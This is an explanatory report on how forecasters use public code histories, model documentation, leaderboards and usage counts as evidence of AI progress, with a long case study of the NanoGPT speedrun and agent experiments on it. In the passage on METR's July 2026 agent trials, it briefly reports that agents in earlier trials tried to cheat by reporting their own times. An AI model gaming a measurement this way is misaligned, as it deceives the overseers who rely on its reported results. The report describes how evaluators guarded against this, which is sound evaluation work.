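# Using code repositories, model documentation and leaderboards as evidence for AI progress

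## The public records that forecasters use besides papers

AI forecasters try to estimate how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving and what they will be able to do in the coming years. Most forecasters have no inside information from the companies that build the strongest systems, so they work from what is public. Research papers are the obvious source, but a good deal of the evidence is in public code, the documents that developers (the companies or groups that train models) publish with their models, leaderboards that rank models by test scores or votes, and researchers' corrections to papers they have already posted online.

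Hardly anyone makes these records for forecasters. Programmers save their code so they can work together, and a company that publishes test scores usually has a product to sell. How much an outsider can learn from a record depends a lot on who made it and why.

### Who makes the records, and what trace they leave

Programmers keep code in repositories, which store every past version of the files in them. Many are open to anyone on the website GitHub. A saved change is called a commit, and GitHub's documentation page *Commits* explains that each one has a unique identifier tied to the exact change, its time and its author. Someone outside the team can propose a change by sending a pull request, which the maintainers may merge or reject. A repository can therefore show who improved what, and on which day, in far more detail than a paper usually gives. However, this history can be altered, because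 an operation called rebasing lets a programmer rework and reorder a series of commits.

Developers write the documentation for their own models. The model card is a short document that describes a model's intended use, training and test results. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the card is a text file in the model's repository, so its earlier versions are saved, as they are for code. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a card should include the model's limitations, training settings, datasets and evaluation results. The uploader enters those results, and linking to their source is optional. Leading developers also publish a longer document, the system card, which covers capability and safety tests.

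California law now requires some of this documentation. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the National Law Review, this applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

Universities, companies and volunteers all run leaderboards. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, found 1,045 of them for models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than half on the website Papers with Code. The operators want an up-to-date ranking, the developers want a good place on it, and software engineers want help choosing a model. An entry is often just a name, a date, a score and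 a link. Entries can also disappear. Of 379 leaderboards on Hugging Face, Zhao and colleagues discarded 101 because they persistently failed to run and another 94 because they duplicated others.

Researchers publish corrections to their own preprints, which are papers posted publicly before or without peer review. Most AI preprints appear on the server arXiv. An author who finds a mistake there can replace the paper, which adds a new numbered version, or withdraw it, which adds a version with a stated reason and no text. Earlier versions stay online permanently either way, under the rules in *Submission Version Availability*. Describing the changes in the comment field is optional, so a reader sometimes has to compare two versions line by line to find out which number changed.

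### Why papers are not enough

The developers of the best models no longer publish how they made them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, covers 95 notable models from 2025, 87 of them from industry. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the parameter counts, training dataset sizes and training times of their most resource-intensive models.

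In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) score companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this probably overstates the decline in disclosure, because the team rewrote many of the criteria and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. A clearer sign of declining disclosure is that AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP) in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found no company that adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on, which matters to anyone using those results.

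Legal requirements have not yet closed the gap. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they could find no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although several small open-source teams had written good ones.

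Papers that test finished models have a different weakness, because the models they test tend to be old. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and coding. They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into one score per model. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of the test, which is about a third more than the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested models and the best available ones grew by roughly 4 points a year.

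The direction of this result looks solid, but its size is less certain because the headline figure depends heavily on estimated test dates. Fewer than one in five of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the date of the test. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may also tend to choose newer models, so the true gap across the whole literature could lie between the two figures. Neither figure includes the months of writing and review that follow the test.

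Evidence from medicine suggests that studies cover old models more because of which models researchers choose than because research is slow. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and 3 months for preprints. Of the trials, 62% used a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families that still receive new releases, trials were no further behind than other studies, though only 22 trials fell in that group, so slow research could still have some effect.

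A study of an old model can remain authoritative about that model, as *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out. This audit covered 40 hand-picked publications in which the newest model was typically about nine months old. Readers make a mistake when they treat such a study as a statement about the present. Authors invite that mistake by generalizing. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that just over half of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general, without limiting them to the models tested.

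Many results never appear in papers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an AI system must fix real problems that users reported in public code. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, reviewed the 133 entries on its leaderboard up to September 2025 and searched company websites, blogs and LinkedIn for an account of each. Companies had submitted 74 of the entries. The code behind 51 was closed, and for 18 Martinez and Franch could not find which language model the system used. Entries often provide little information besides a score, but a forecaster who ignored everything outside papers would miss much of this leaderboard, including its top score at the time, which came from a closed system.

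### Level, rate, inputs and use

Forecasters use these records to estimate four quantities. The level of capability is what a system can do at a given date, and the rate of change is how fast that level rises. Inputs are the compute, data and research work that go into improving systems. Use is how many people and organisations run the systems, and for what. Each is evidence about the others, but much weaker evidence than people often assume.

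The best-known chart in the field can show how capable a model is without showing how fast models have improved over a few months. METR, a research group in California, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer needs for them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, released two months earlier. The usual pace had been a doubling every six or seven months, so this looked like a sharp acceleration. But METR's range for the new model ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the previous leader stood at 6 hours, the bottom of that range means no progress and the top means an elevenfold jump. The estimate was good enough to show that the model was very capable,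 but close to useless for working out the speed of progress over two months, because an error that hardly matters when judging one model can be larger than the difference between two models measured a short time apart.

People also confuse inputs with capability level, sometimes because "frontier" can refer to either. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) documents a database of over two thousand models for research on trends, and it counts a model as "frontier" if its training compute was among the ten highest at its release. Gringras and Salahshoor use the word for the public model with the highest capability score. A developer that trains efficiently can therefore have a frontier model in the second sense but not the first.

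Estimates of compute need similar care. Stanford HAI notes that when a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the model's design and the amount of data. If neither is possible, the estimate can be based on benchmark scores. Such an estimate can be a sensible guess about a single model, but it is not evidence that more compute leads to better scores, because it was derived from the scores.

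Usage counts are hard to interpret as evidence of AI progress, though they are easy to collect. Stanford HAI puts the number of AI projects on GitHub at 5.6 million, which measures activity. People adopt software because it is free, easy to install or used by their colleagues, and public download counts don't include powerful models that companies keep for themselves.

### When a record counts as evidence

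A record is good evidence for a claim if it is much likelier to exist when the claim is true than when it is false. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio. It works as a multiplier on the odds that a reader gave the claim beforehand:

odds after seeing the record = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 means that the record should change nobody's mind, however impressive it looks.

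Suppose a developer announces a record score on a programming benchmark, and a reader wants to know whether the new model is really better at programming than the last one. Assume for illustration that a better model would set a record 80% of the time, and that a model that is no better would still do so 20% of the time, through luck or tuning to the test. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a reader who started at even odds should now think it 80% likely that the new model is better.

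Then the reader learns that the developer ran five such benchmarks and announced only the best result. This is selective reporting, which means publishing only the favourable results. The evidence is now that at least one of five tests produced a record. If the tests are independent, a better model would do this with probability 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, and a model that is no better would do it with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The ratio of these probabilities drops to roughly 1.5 and the reader's confidence to about 60%, even though the announced score has not changed.

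If the developer had published all five results and only one was a record, the ratio would have been 1 to 64, strong evidence against the claim. Real benchmarks are less independent than this calculation assumes, because a model that does well on one programming test tends to do well on the next. If all five always agreed, the four unpublished scores would add no information and the ratio would stay at 4. The ratio should usually fall between these two values, and the reader needs to know how many tests the developer ran.

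Outside testing helps only if the testers can publish what they find. In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Such disclosure is useful because readers who know that something is missing can at least allow for it.

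By the same reasoning, some dull records are quite strong evidence. An author gains little by revising a preprint to lower its main result, and would be unlikely to do it if the first version had been right.

Several other problems weaken the link between a score and the ability it should measure:

- Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recall, so a high score becomes likelier even when the ability is missing.
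- A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, repeated attempts or instructions during a test. The score belongs to the model and the scaffold together, and a better scaffold can raise it while the model stays the same.
- Saturation is the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Strong and very strong models then produce nearly the same number, and the likelihood ratio between them approaches 1.
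- Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They find ways to raise the number that do little for the thing it stood for, so a benchmark can lose value as evidence just because developers have started to compete on it.

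## The NanoGPT speedrun as a record of research progress

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It runs in a GitHub repository, where each record is a code change with a date, an author and a description. Forecasters are interested in it because it comes close to measuring algorithmic efficiency, which is how much computation a given result takes with the best known methods. The chips, training text and target stay fixed, so a faster time has to come from better ideas or better code.

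### How the contest works

The task is to train a model to a validation loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on. The loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token based on the preceding text. The contest averages this over about 10.5 million tokens. Since e^3.28 is about 27, a loss of 3.28 is roughly equivalent to narrowing the next token down to 27 equally likely options.

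The target comes from the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in May 2024 reproduced the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. His code took 45 minutes, and the contest counts it as record 1.

Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) set out the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the repository's front page. Contestants may not change the stream of training or validation text or use extra compiler settings, some of which save a few seconds of training but add half an hour of preparation. Because two runs of the same code end at slightly different losses, contestants must also submit enough training logs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the mean loss is at or below the target of 3.28. If the true mean were above the target, logs that good would turn up less than 1% of the time.

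Speed also varies between machines, so the maintainers update the official record by subtracting each new entry's measured improvement over the previous record's code. METR, the group behind the task-length estimates described earlier, gives an example in which the official record was 86.10 seconds. A contestant who reran that code got 86.74 seconds, and got 86.22 with an improved version. A maintainer verified the 0.52-second difference and subtracted it from the official time, which made the new record 85.58 seconds. Someone who runs the record code may well get a slightly different time from the official one.

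The checks have missed some errors. Contestants who only make the code run faster, without changing how the model learns, don't have to test the loss, since it shouldn't change. In 2025 one contestant tested it anyway and found that records 23 and 24, and very probably 22 and 25, reached a mean loss of 3.281, just above the target. Keller Jordan, who started the contest, thought the most likely cause was a change he had made when re-timing record 21, and he let all four stand. Those four records took about 4% off the time, so the effect on the overall trend is tiny. The error would have been much harder to find if the code had been private.

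### From 45 minutes to 86 seconds

In April 2026 METR published an analysis of the speedrun's full history up to March. In 22 months, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. One METR researcher, with help from the coding agent Claude Code, classified every merged pull request by how deep its idea was and where the idea came from.

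The scale for depth has four levels. A shallow change is one such as installing a newer library or adjusting a setting, and a moderate change takes some expertise to adapt. A deep change is a novel idea or a non-obvious borrowing from another area, and a breakthrough is new research that others later adopt widely. Shallow and moderate changes together account for about 21x of the 31x speedup. Because speedups multiply, deep changes and breakthroughs account for only about 1.5x. One of the largest gains came from record 12, in which a contributor cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03 by moving the code to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool that was sophisticated but fairly easy to use.

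METR's breakdown by origin is more useful for forecasting:

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Imported: taken directly from a paper or library | 6.7x | 55% |
| Adapted: existing work with significant changes | 3.0x | 32% |
| Invented: the core idea began in the speedrun | 1.6x | 14% |

The product of the three factors is 6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6 = 32, which differs from 31 only because of rounding. The shares are based on the logarithms of the factors, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

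Only one of the first 20 records used an idea invented in the speedrun, compared with a third of the later records. The early contestants were mostly catching up with published research. These categories depend on one person's judgment, and some cases are debatable. METR released the full dataset, so readers can reclassify the records and recalculate the shares.

### Muon and the ignored setting

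The one early invention was Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and Bernstein introduced in record 3 on 4 October 2024. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's weights based on gradients, which measure how each weight affects the loss.

The weights form matrices, and so do the changes. A typical change is much stronger in some directions than in others, and Muon makes the strengths roughly equal. Any matrix G can be written as U S Vᵀ, where S is a diagonal matrix that holds the strengths, and Muon replaces G with something close to U Vᵀ. Doing this exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales G down until no strength exceeds 1 and then applies the following formula five times, using only matrix multiplications, which have the effect of updating every strength s at once:

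s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71, while a strength of 1 ends at 0.70. Two directions whose strengths differed tenfold therefore end up with almost the same strength.

In record 3, Muon cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Later records refined it: record 6 spread its extra computation across the chips, record 38 replaced its formula with a better one, and record 41 switched to a variant called NorMuon. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, were later trained with Muon. A forecaster reading the repository in October 2024 could have seen the method long before those models came out, but record 3 gave no evidence that it would work at their scale.

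METR classifies Muon as invented in the speedrun, but Jordan and colleagues say many of its design choices came from an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They credit the idea for its fast formula to a draft paper by Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. Record 3, which introduced Muon, is the only one of the first 41 records with no training log.

The Station, an AI system built by Dualverse AI, set record 72. *The Station* (2025) describes it as a persistent environment in which several agents choose their own hypotheses and interact, without a central manager assigning the work. To set the record, the system raised the minimum learning rate (the size of the steps the optimizer takes) and added a stage of training on short sequences. It also found an error that human contributors had missed for months, in which the compiled code silently ignored window_size, the setting that controls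 how far back in the text the model looks.

The earlier times are still valid despite the bug, because those runs did reach the target that fast. But the bug means that people had partly misunderstood why the code was fast, even though many skilled people were reading every line. Classifications like METR's depend on contributors' descriptions, so they are less reliable than the times.

### What 31x means as a yearly rate

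A 31x speedup over 22 months, or 1.83 years, is 31^(1/1.83), or about 6.5x a year. According to METR, Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill separately estimated that FLOP efficiency has improved far more slowly since GPT-2, at roughly 1.6x to 1.7x a year.

Most of the difference comes from the number of years. Karpathy's baseline dated from 2024 but reproduced a model from 2019, so contestants could apply five years of other people's published ideas within a few months. Spreading the same 31x over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 gives a rate of 31^(1/7), or 1.63x a year, which is within the range of the two estimates.

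The contest's dates support this explanation. The first 20 records cut the time to 2.99 minutes in under eight months, a 15x speedup and a pace of about 70x a year. Contestants then needed about 14 months to get from record 21, which takes 3.01 minutes under the later timing rules, to 1.43 minutes. That is a 2.1x speedup, or roughly 1.9x a year. Progress slowed to near the long-run estimate once they had used up most of the backlog.

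The two rates also measure different things, since the contest measures seconds and Gundlach and Whitfill count arithmetic operations. A contestant can save seconds by using the chips better, without saving any operations. This difference probably explains much less of the gap. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the front page from February 2025, lists the training text needed as 0.73 billion tokens, down from 10 billion. The speedup was then 15x and the reduction in text was 14x, so nearly all of the speedup had come from learning more from each token. For a later stretch in 2025, a contributor's account, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, lists rough savings for 16 changes, which total about 19 seconds from machine learning ideas and 9 from engineering.

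The pace also depends on who happens to be taking part. Nobody set a record between 26 January and 24 May 2025, though the time has halved since then. A forecaster looking at the repository that spring could easily have concluded that the contest was near its limit. A rate measured over a few months depends as much on contributors' free time as on how hard the remaining problems are.

### The failures nobody commits

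A code history contains the ideas that worked, so using it to estimate how productive research is leads to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that survived.

METR's interviews with two of the most prolific contributors give some idea of how large this bias is. One contributor spent about three days over Christmas trying some 30 ideas. Most failed, and the one that worked became record 58, which cut the time by 3.1%. Record 34 took around 25 hours, including about 20 on mostly unsuccessful exploration. The size of a code change is a poor guide to the work behind it. METR had a language model read each pull request and estimate the hours involved. For record 46, it estimated about 7 hours, while the contributor reported 40.

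This bias affects claims about how much work the speedup took, but not the 31x itself, which is real however many attempts failed along the way. METR estimates that all the records up to April 2026 took 1,650 hours of work, or about $250,000 at $150 an hour. That excludes work by people whose papers the contestants borrowed from and by people who tried the contest but never set a record. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the top 10 of 38 contributors produced 90% of the speedup, since this makes it less likely that many other contestants went uncounted. But all 38 succeeded at least once, so the figure is weak evidence about how many people tried and failed.

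### What AI agents have contributed

Josifoski, Foster and colleagues (2025) turned the speedrun into the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent gets the code for one record and has to reproduce the improvement people made next, with or without hints. The agents of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

By April 2026 the official history listed four new records credited to AI systems, each shared with a human. Besides the Station's, they were record 32 by Hiverge, record 60 by Locus and record 69 by Aster. *Aster* (2026) reports speedups of 1.3% for Hiverge, 0.9% for Locus and 1.6% for Aster, which cut the time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2. These three are ordinary in size, since the average speedup since record 21 has been about 1.3%. METR rates all four records as shallow to moderate but warns against concluding that agents can't have deep ideas, because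 four recent human records picked at random would look much the same.

It is also hard to infer from the four records how autonomously the agents worked or what resources they needed. None of the teams disclosed how much computing the agents used, and METR doesn't know how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work. An agent's pull request can look the same whether it found a 1% speedup in an afternoon or needed thousands of attempts.

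In July 2026 METR tried to fill this gap by running agents itself and counting what they spent. It proposed measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would improve a given piece of work by the same amount. The agent is better value below that budget and the human above it. The measure assumes that agents run out of ideas sooner than people do, so an agent that stayed ahead at every budget would have no horizon.

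METR estimated the cost of human progress using the interviews and the language model's estimates. The two contributors had spent 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours for each 1%. The language model's estimates, after METR corrected them for being too low, gave around 16 hours. At $150 an hour, 16 hours of work costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500 for each 1%.

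METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and up to five days to improve on record 78. Agents in earlier trials had tried to cheat, for example by reporting their own times, so METR put the timer and the scoring in files the agents couldn't edit. Afterwards, METR reran each reported improvement at least 40 times.

The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes these two made and called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have merged about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

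The dollar figures depend heavily on how much human progress is assumed to cost. If a 1% speedup costs $1,000 of human work, the horizons of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 fall to $120 and $160. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. The speedups themselves are more reliable, and each model's speedup amounts to that of one or two typical human records.

Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models and tools for training them, gave agents far more computing power in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026). It used a separate track of the contest, which is scored by the number of training steps and lets contestants change only the optimizer and related settings. Two agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better one, using Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. But the agents could read other people's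 pull requests, and their best solutions relied on methods they found there. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents made no progress. People also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the work.

In a second experiment in August, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access. The models started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was by then 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. METR's July figures are probably too low for newer models, because its two best performers were far behind Fable 5 in this experiment. Still, no run produced a fundamentally new method. The stronger models mostly had the same ideas as the weaker ones, but they tested them more carefully and returned to ideas that had failed earlier.

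Agents have also kept improving the best times in the original contest. In June 2026 the company Recursive announced in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* that its automated system had beaten the best time. On NanoChat Autoresearch, a separate benchmark for training the best small language model on a small compute budget, the system reached the previous best loss 1.3x faster.

### Agents that have read the answers

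The speedrun's openness makes it easy to check but a worse test for AI, because a language model may have learned the winning ideas from the repository during training (contamination). METR saw this in runs that started from record 12, set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and began with one that a person had added in record 14. METR did not use those runs as evidence.

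Starting from a recent record mostly avoids the problem. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none could describe any. But recent code already includes improvements by agents, which leaves fewer easy ones for the next agent to find.

A developer can also train a model on the contest itself. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes an agent trained this way, starting from past leaderboard submissions. Such an agent may become very good at the speedrun without becoming much better at other research. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train on the contest, so a high score from one of their models is weaker evidence of general research ability than it looks.

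### Whether the gains carry over to large models

A model with 124 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and some tricks that help it won't help a large one. Jordan expects this to be true of logit softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's raw predictions can get. The contest can also miss the innovations that matter most at scale. METR points to work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with model size. The contest also can't measure the benefits of better training data, because the rules fix the data.

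Evidence from somewhat larger models suggests that much of the speedup carries over. The contest has a second track for a model with 350 million parameters, nearly three times the size of the model in the small track. In January 2025, when the small track had reached a 15x speedup, Jordan scaled up its code and cut the time on the larger model from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12x speedup. In an earlier test, Jordan and colleagues scaled the October 2024 code up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 of that size for $233. Karpathy's version had cost $576, so this was a 2.5x saving, compared with a speedup of about 3.5x on the small model at the time.

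Karpathy has since used the contest's ideas in his own project, nanochat. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he reported that he could beat the original GPT-2 for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. He added that many of the latest improvements had come from the speedrun. The cost fell about 2.5x a year, but this reflects cheaper computing as well as better methods.

All of these models are very small compared with the ones that leading developers sell. Muon is the best evidence that records can carry over to that scale, but one success isn't enough to estimate what fraction of the others would. The late pace of about 1.9x a year is a reasonable estimate of how fast an open community improves the training of small models on fixed data. A forecaster can't tell from the repository whether progress at the largest scale is faster or slower.

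## Commits, stars and downloads as measures of use

The speedrun is a single repository, and its maintainers check every record. Forecasters also use totals across millions of repositories that nobody checks, such as commits by AI agents, a project's stars (public bookmarks by GitHub users) or a model's downloads. These totals are mainly evidence of use, but because they often rise very fast, people tend to read them as evidence of capability or output too.

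### How researchers find AI-written code

A coding agent is an AI system that can edit files, run tests and submit changes on its own. Many agents leave traces that identify their work. Claude Code usually adds itself as a co-author in the commit message, Codex starts the name of its branch (a separate line of work in a repository) with "codex/", and Devin uses a bot account. Agents also leave instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these traces for dozens of agents.

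An agent's signature on a commit is good evidence that the agent took part, but a missing signature is weak evidence that no agent did, because developers can turn signing off. Over 40% of the projects with some trace of an agent had no commits with such a signature, and Robbes and colleagues couldn't tell whether agents had worked there without signing or had not worked there at all. Counts of bot accounts miss even more agent activity, because Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the developer's own account, as *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains.

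*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses internal data on GitHub's Copilot agent to measure how much public traces undercount its users. The traces identified only 24.2% of the people who used the agent in November 2025.

The other method is to train a classifier to recognise AI-written code by its style. Daniotti et al. (2026) did this for Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). Their human examples were mostly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To get AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The two sets therefore did similar jobs and differed mainly in style. Given a random AI function and a random human one, the classifier gives the AI function the higher score about 96% of the time.

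Daniotti et al. used about 31 million commits, made by 160,097 developers in six countries from 2019 to 2024, to estimate the share of Python functions written by AI. For the end of 2024, their estimates were 29% in the US, 23% to 24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. The shares in Russia and China were lower still.

A classifier can catch unsigned code, but it also mislabels some human code:

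measured share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

A classifier that catches 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones would report a 10% share even if nobody used AI, and would report a true share of 29% as 33%. Researchers can correct for this if they know both error rates, but the rates change as new models come out and people's own coding style changes. Daniotti et al. found that their classifier still worked on newer models and on code from real conversations, though somewhat less accurately. Their estimate of AI's share among people new to GitHub also fell from 41% in the preprint, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), to 37% in the journal version.

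The 29% figure predates the spread of coding agents, so it is far out of date as a measure of current use. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of agents in 72% of 12,794 projects started after August 2025, compared with 26% of older projects. The count dates from April 2026. The 72% is probably too high for new projects in general, because a project needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code to qualify, and agents help young projects reach those thresholds quickly.

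Within the sampled projects, though, the count of agent commits is probably too low. The median commit that looked human added 29 lines in the new projects and 10 in the older ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly wrote so much more per commit, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits without signing them.

GitHub's own figures count pull requests rather than projects. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) reports that agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an independent tracker that samples only public pull requests, found agent markers on 32.5% of its sample up to 27 September.

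### How often maintainers merge agents' work

In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) used signatures to build AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five agents. The first version contained 456,535 pull requests, up to 22 June 2025. The later version, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), extends the period by less than six weeks and contains 932,791.

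Merge rates are some evidence of quality, since a merge means that someone accepted the work, but they depend on which pull requests are counted. In repositories with more than 500 stars, Li and colleagues found that maintainers had merged 76.8% of a comparison sample of human pull requests and a smaller share of every agent's, but many of the agents' pull requests were still open. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) used a later sample, from repositories with at least 100 stars and permissive licences, and kept only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. The table shows how much these choices affect merge rates. Its middle column is recalculated from Li and colleagues' merged and rejected shares.

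| Who opened it | Merged, of all | Merged, of closed | Merged, of closed with outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 83% | not measured |
| Codex | 65.3% | 75% | 77.9% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 62% | 71.9% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 71% | 74.5% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 50% | 61.6% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 54% | 68.0% |

In their catalogue of traces, Robbes and colleagues cite the tracking site PRArena, which in October 2025 showed merge rates of 86.6% for Codex and 63.2% for Copilot. Excluding draft pull requests raised Copilot's rate to 93.1%. Developers using Codex tend to refine the work privately and open a pull request when they like the result, while Copilot opens a draft early and revises it in public. Differences in raw merge rates therefore mostly reflect these ways of working.

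A merge is also weaker evidence of quality than it sounds. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, only 39.7% of agent pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's. In Li and colleagues' sample, the median time to merge for merged Codex pull requests was 18 minutes. Many merges are therefore just developers accepting their own agent's code, though human work often gets no formal review either.

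The gap in merge rates has since reversed. *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, summarises GitHub's annual Octoverse report from October 2026. In February, developers merged 83% of pull requests with detected agent involvement within two weeks, against about 86% of the others. By September the rate had risen to 90% for agents and had not changed for the others. Better agents are a likely reason, but developers may also be giving them easier tasks or reviewing their work less carefully.

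### More code, but not much more software

Demirer and colleagues studied what happens after developers adopt AI tools, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers in the same year might be using AI without leaving a trace. They compared each adopter with their match 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

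Together, the three generations raised commits by 180%, or 2.8x. Lines of code rose 17x and pull requests 2.5x, but the number of projects a developer worked on rose only 1.5x and software releases 1.3x, or 30%. Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the gap, because the agents that work alone can't publish releases and so add only to the commit figure. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145% and releases by the same 30%.

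Developers might adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy, which would inflate all of these effects. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular tool unrelated to AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits after adoption. The timing of adoption could therefore explain some of the AI effect, but not most of it.

Demirer and colleagues' explanation for the gap is that people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to ship. They model software as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with human work. If a tool multiplies one stage's output by A and the human work at the next stage stays fixed, their fitted model implies that the next stage's output grows by a factor of

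(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3. For that increase, the formula gives 1.5x as many edited files, which is about what Demirer and colleagues observed. Even with unlimited code, the increase in edited files can't exceed a factor of 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. The model is very simplified, and they don't treat it as a measurement of the real process, but it shows how an enormous rise in code can produce a modest rise in finished software.

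The same pattern appears after software is released. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the surge to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's stores.

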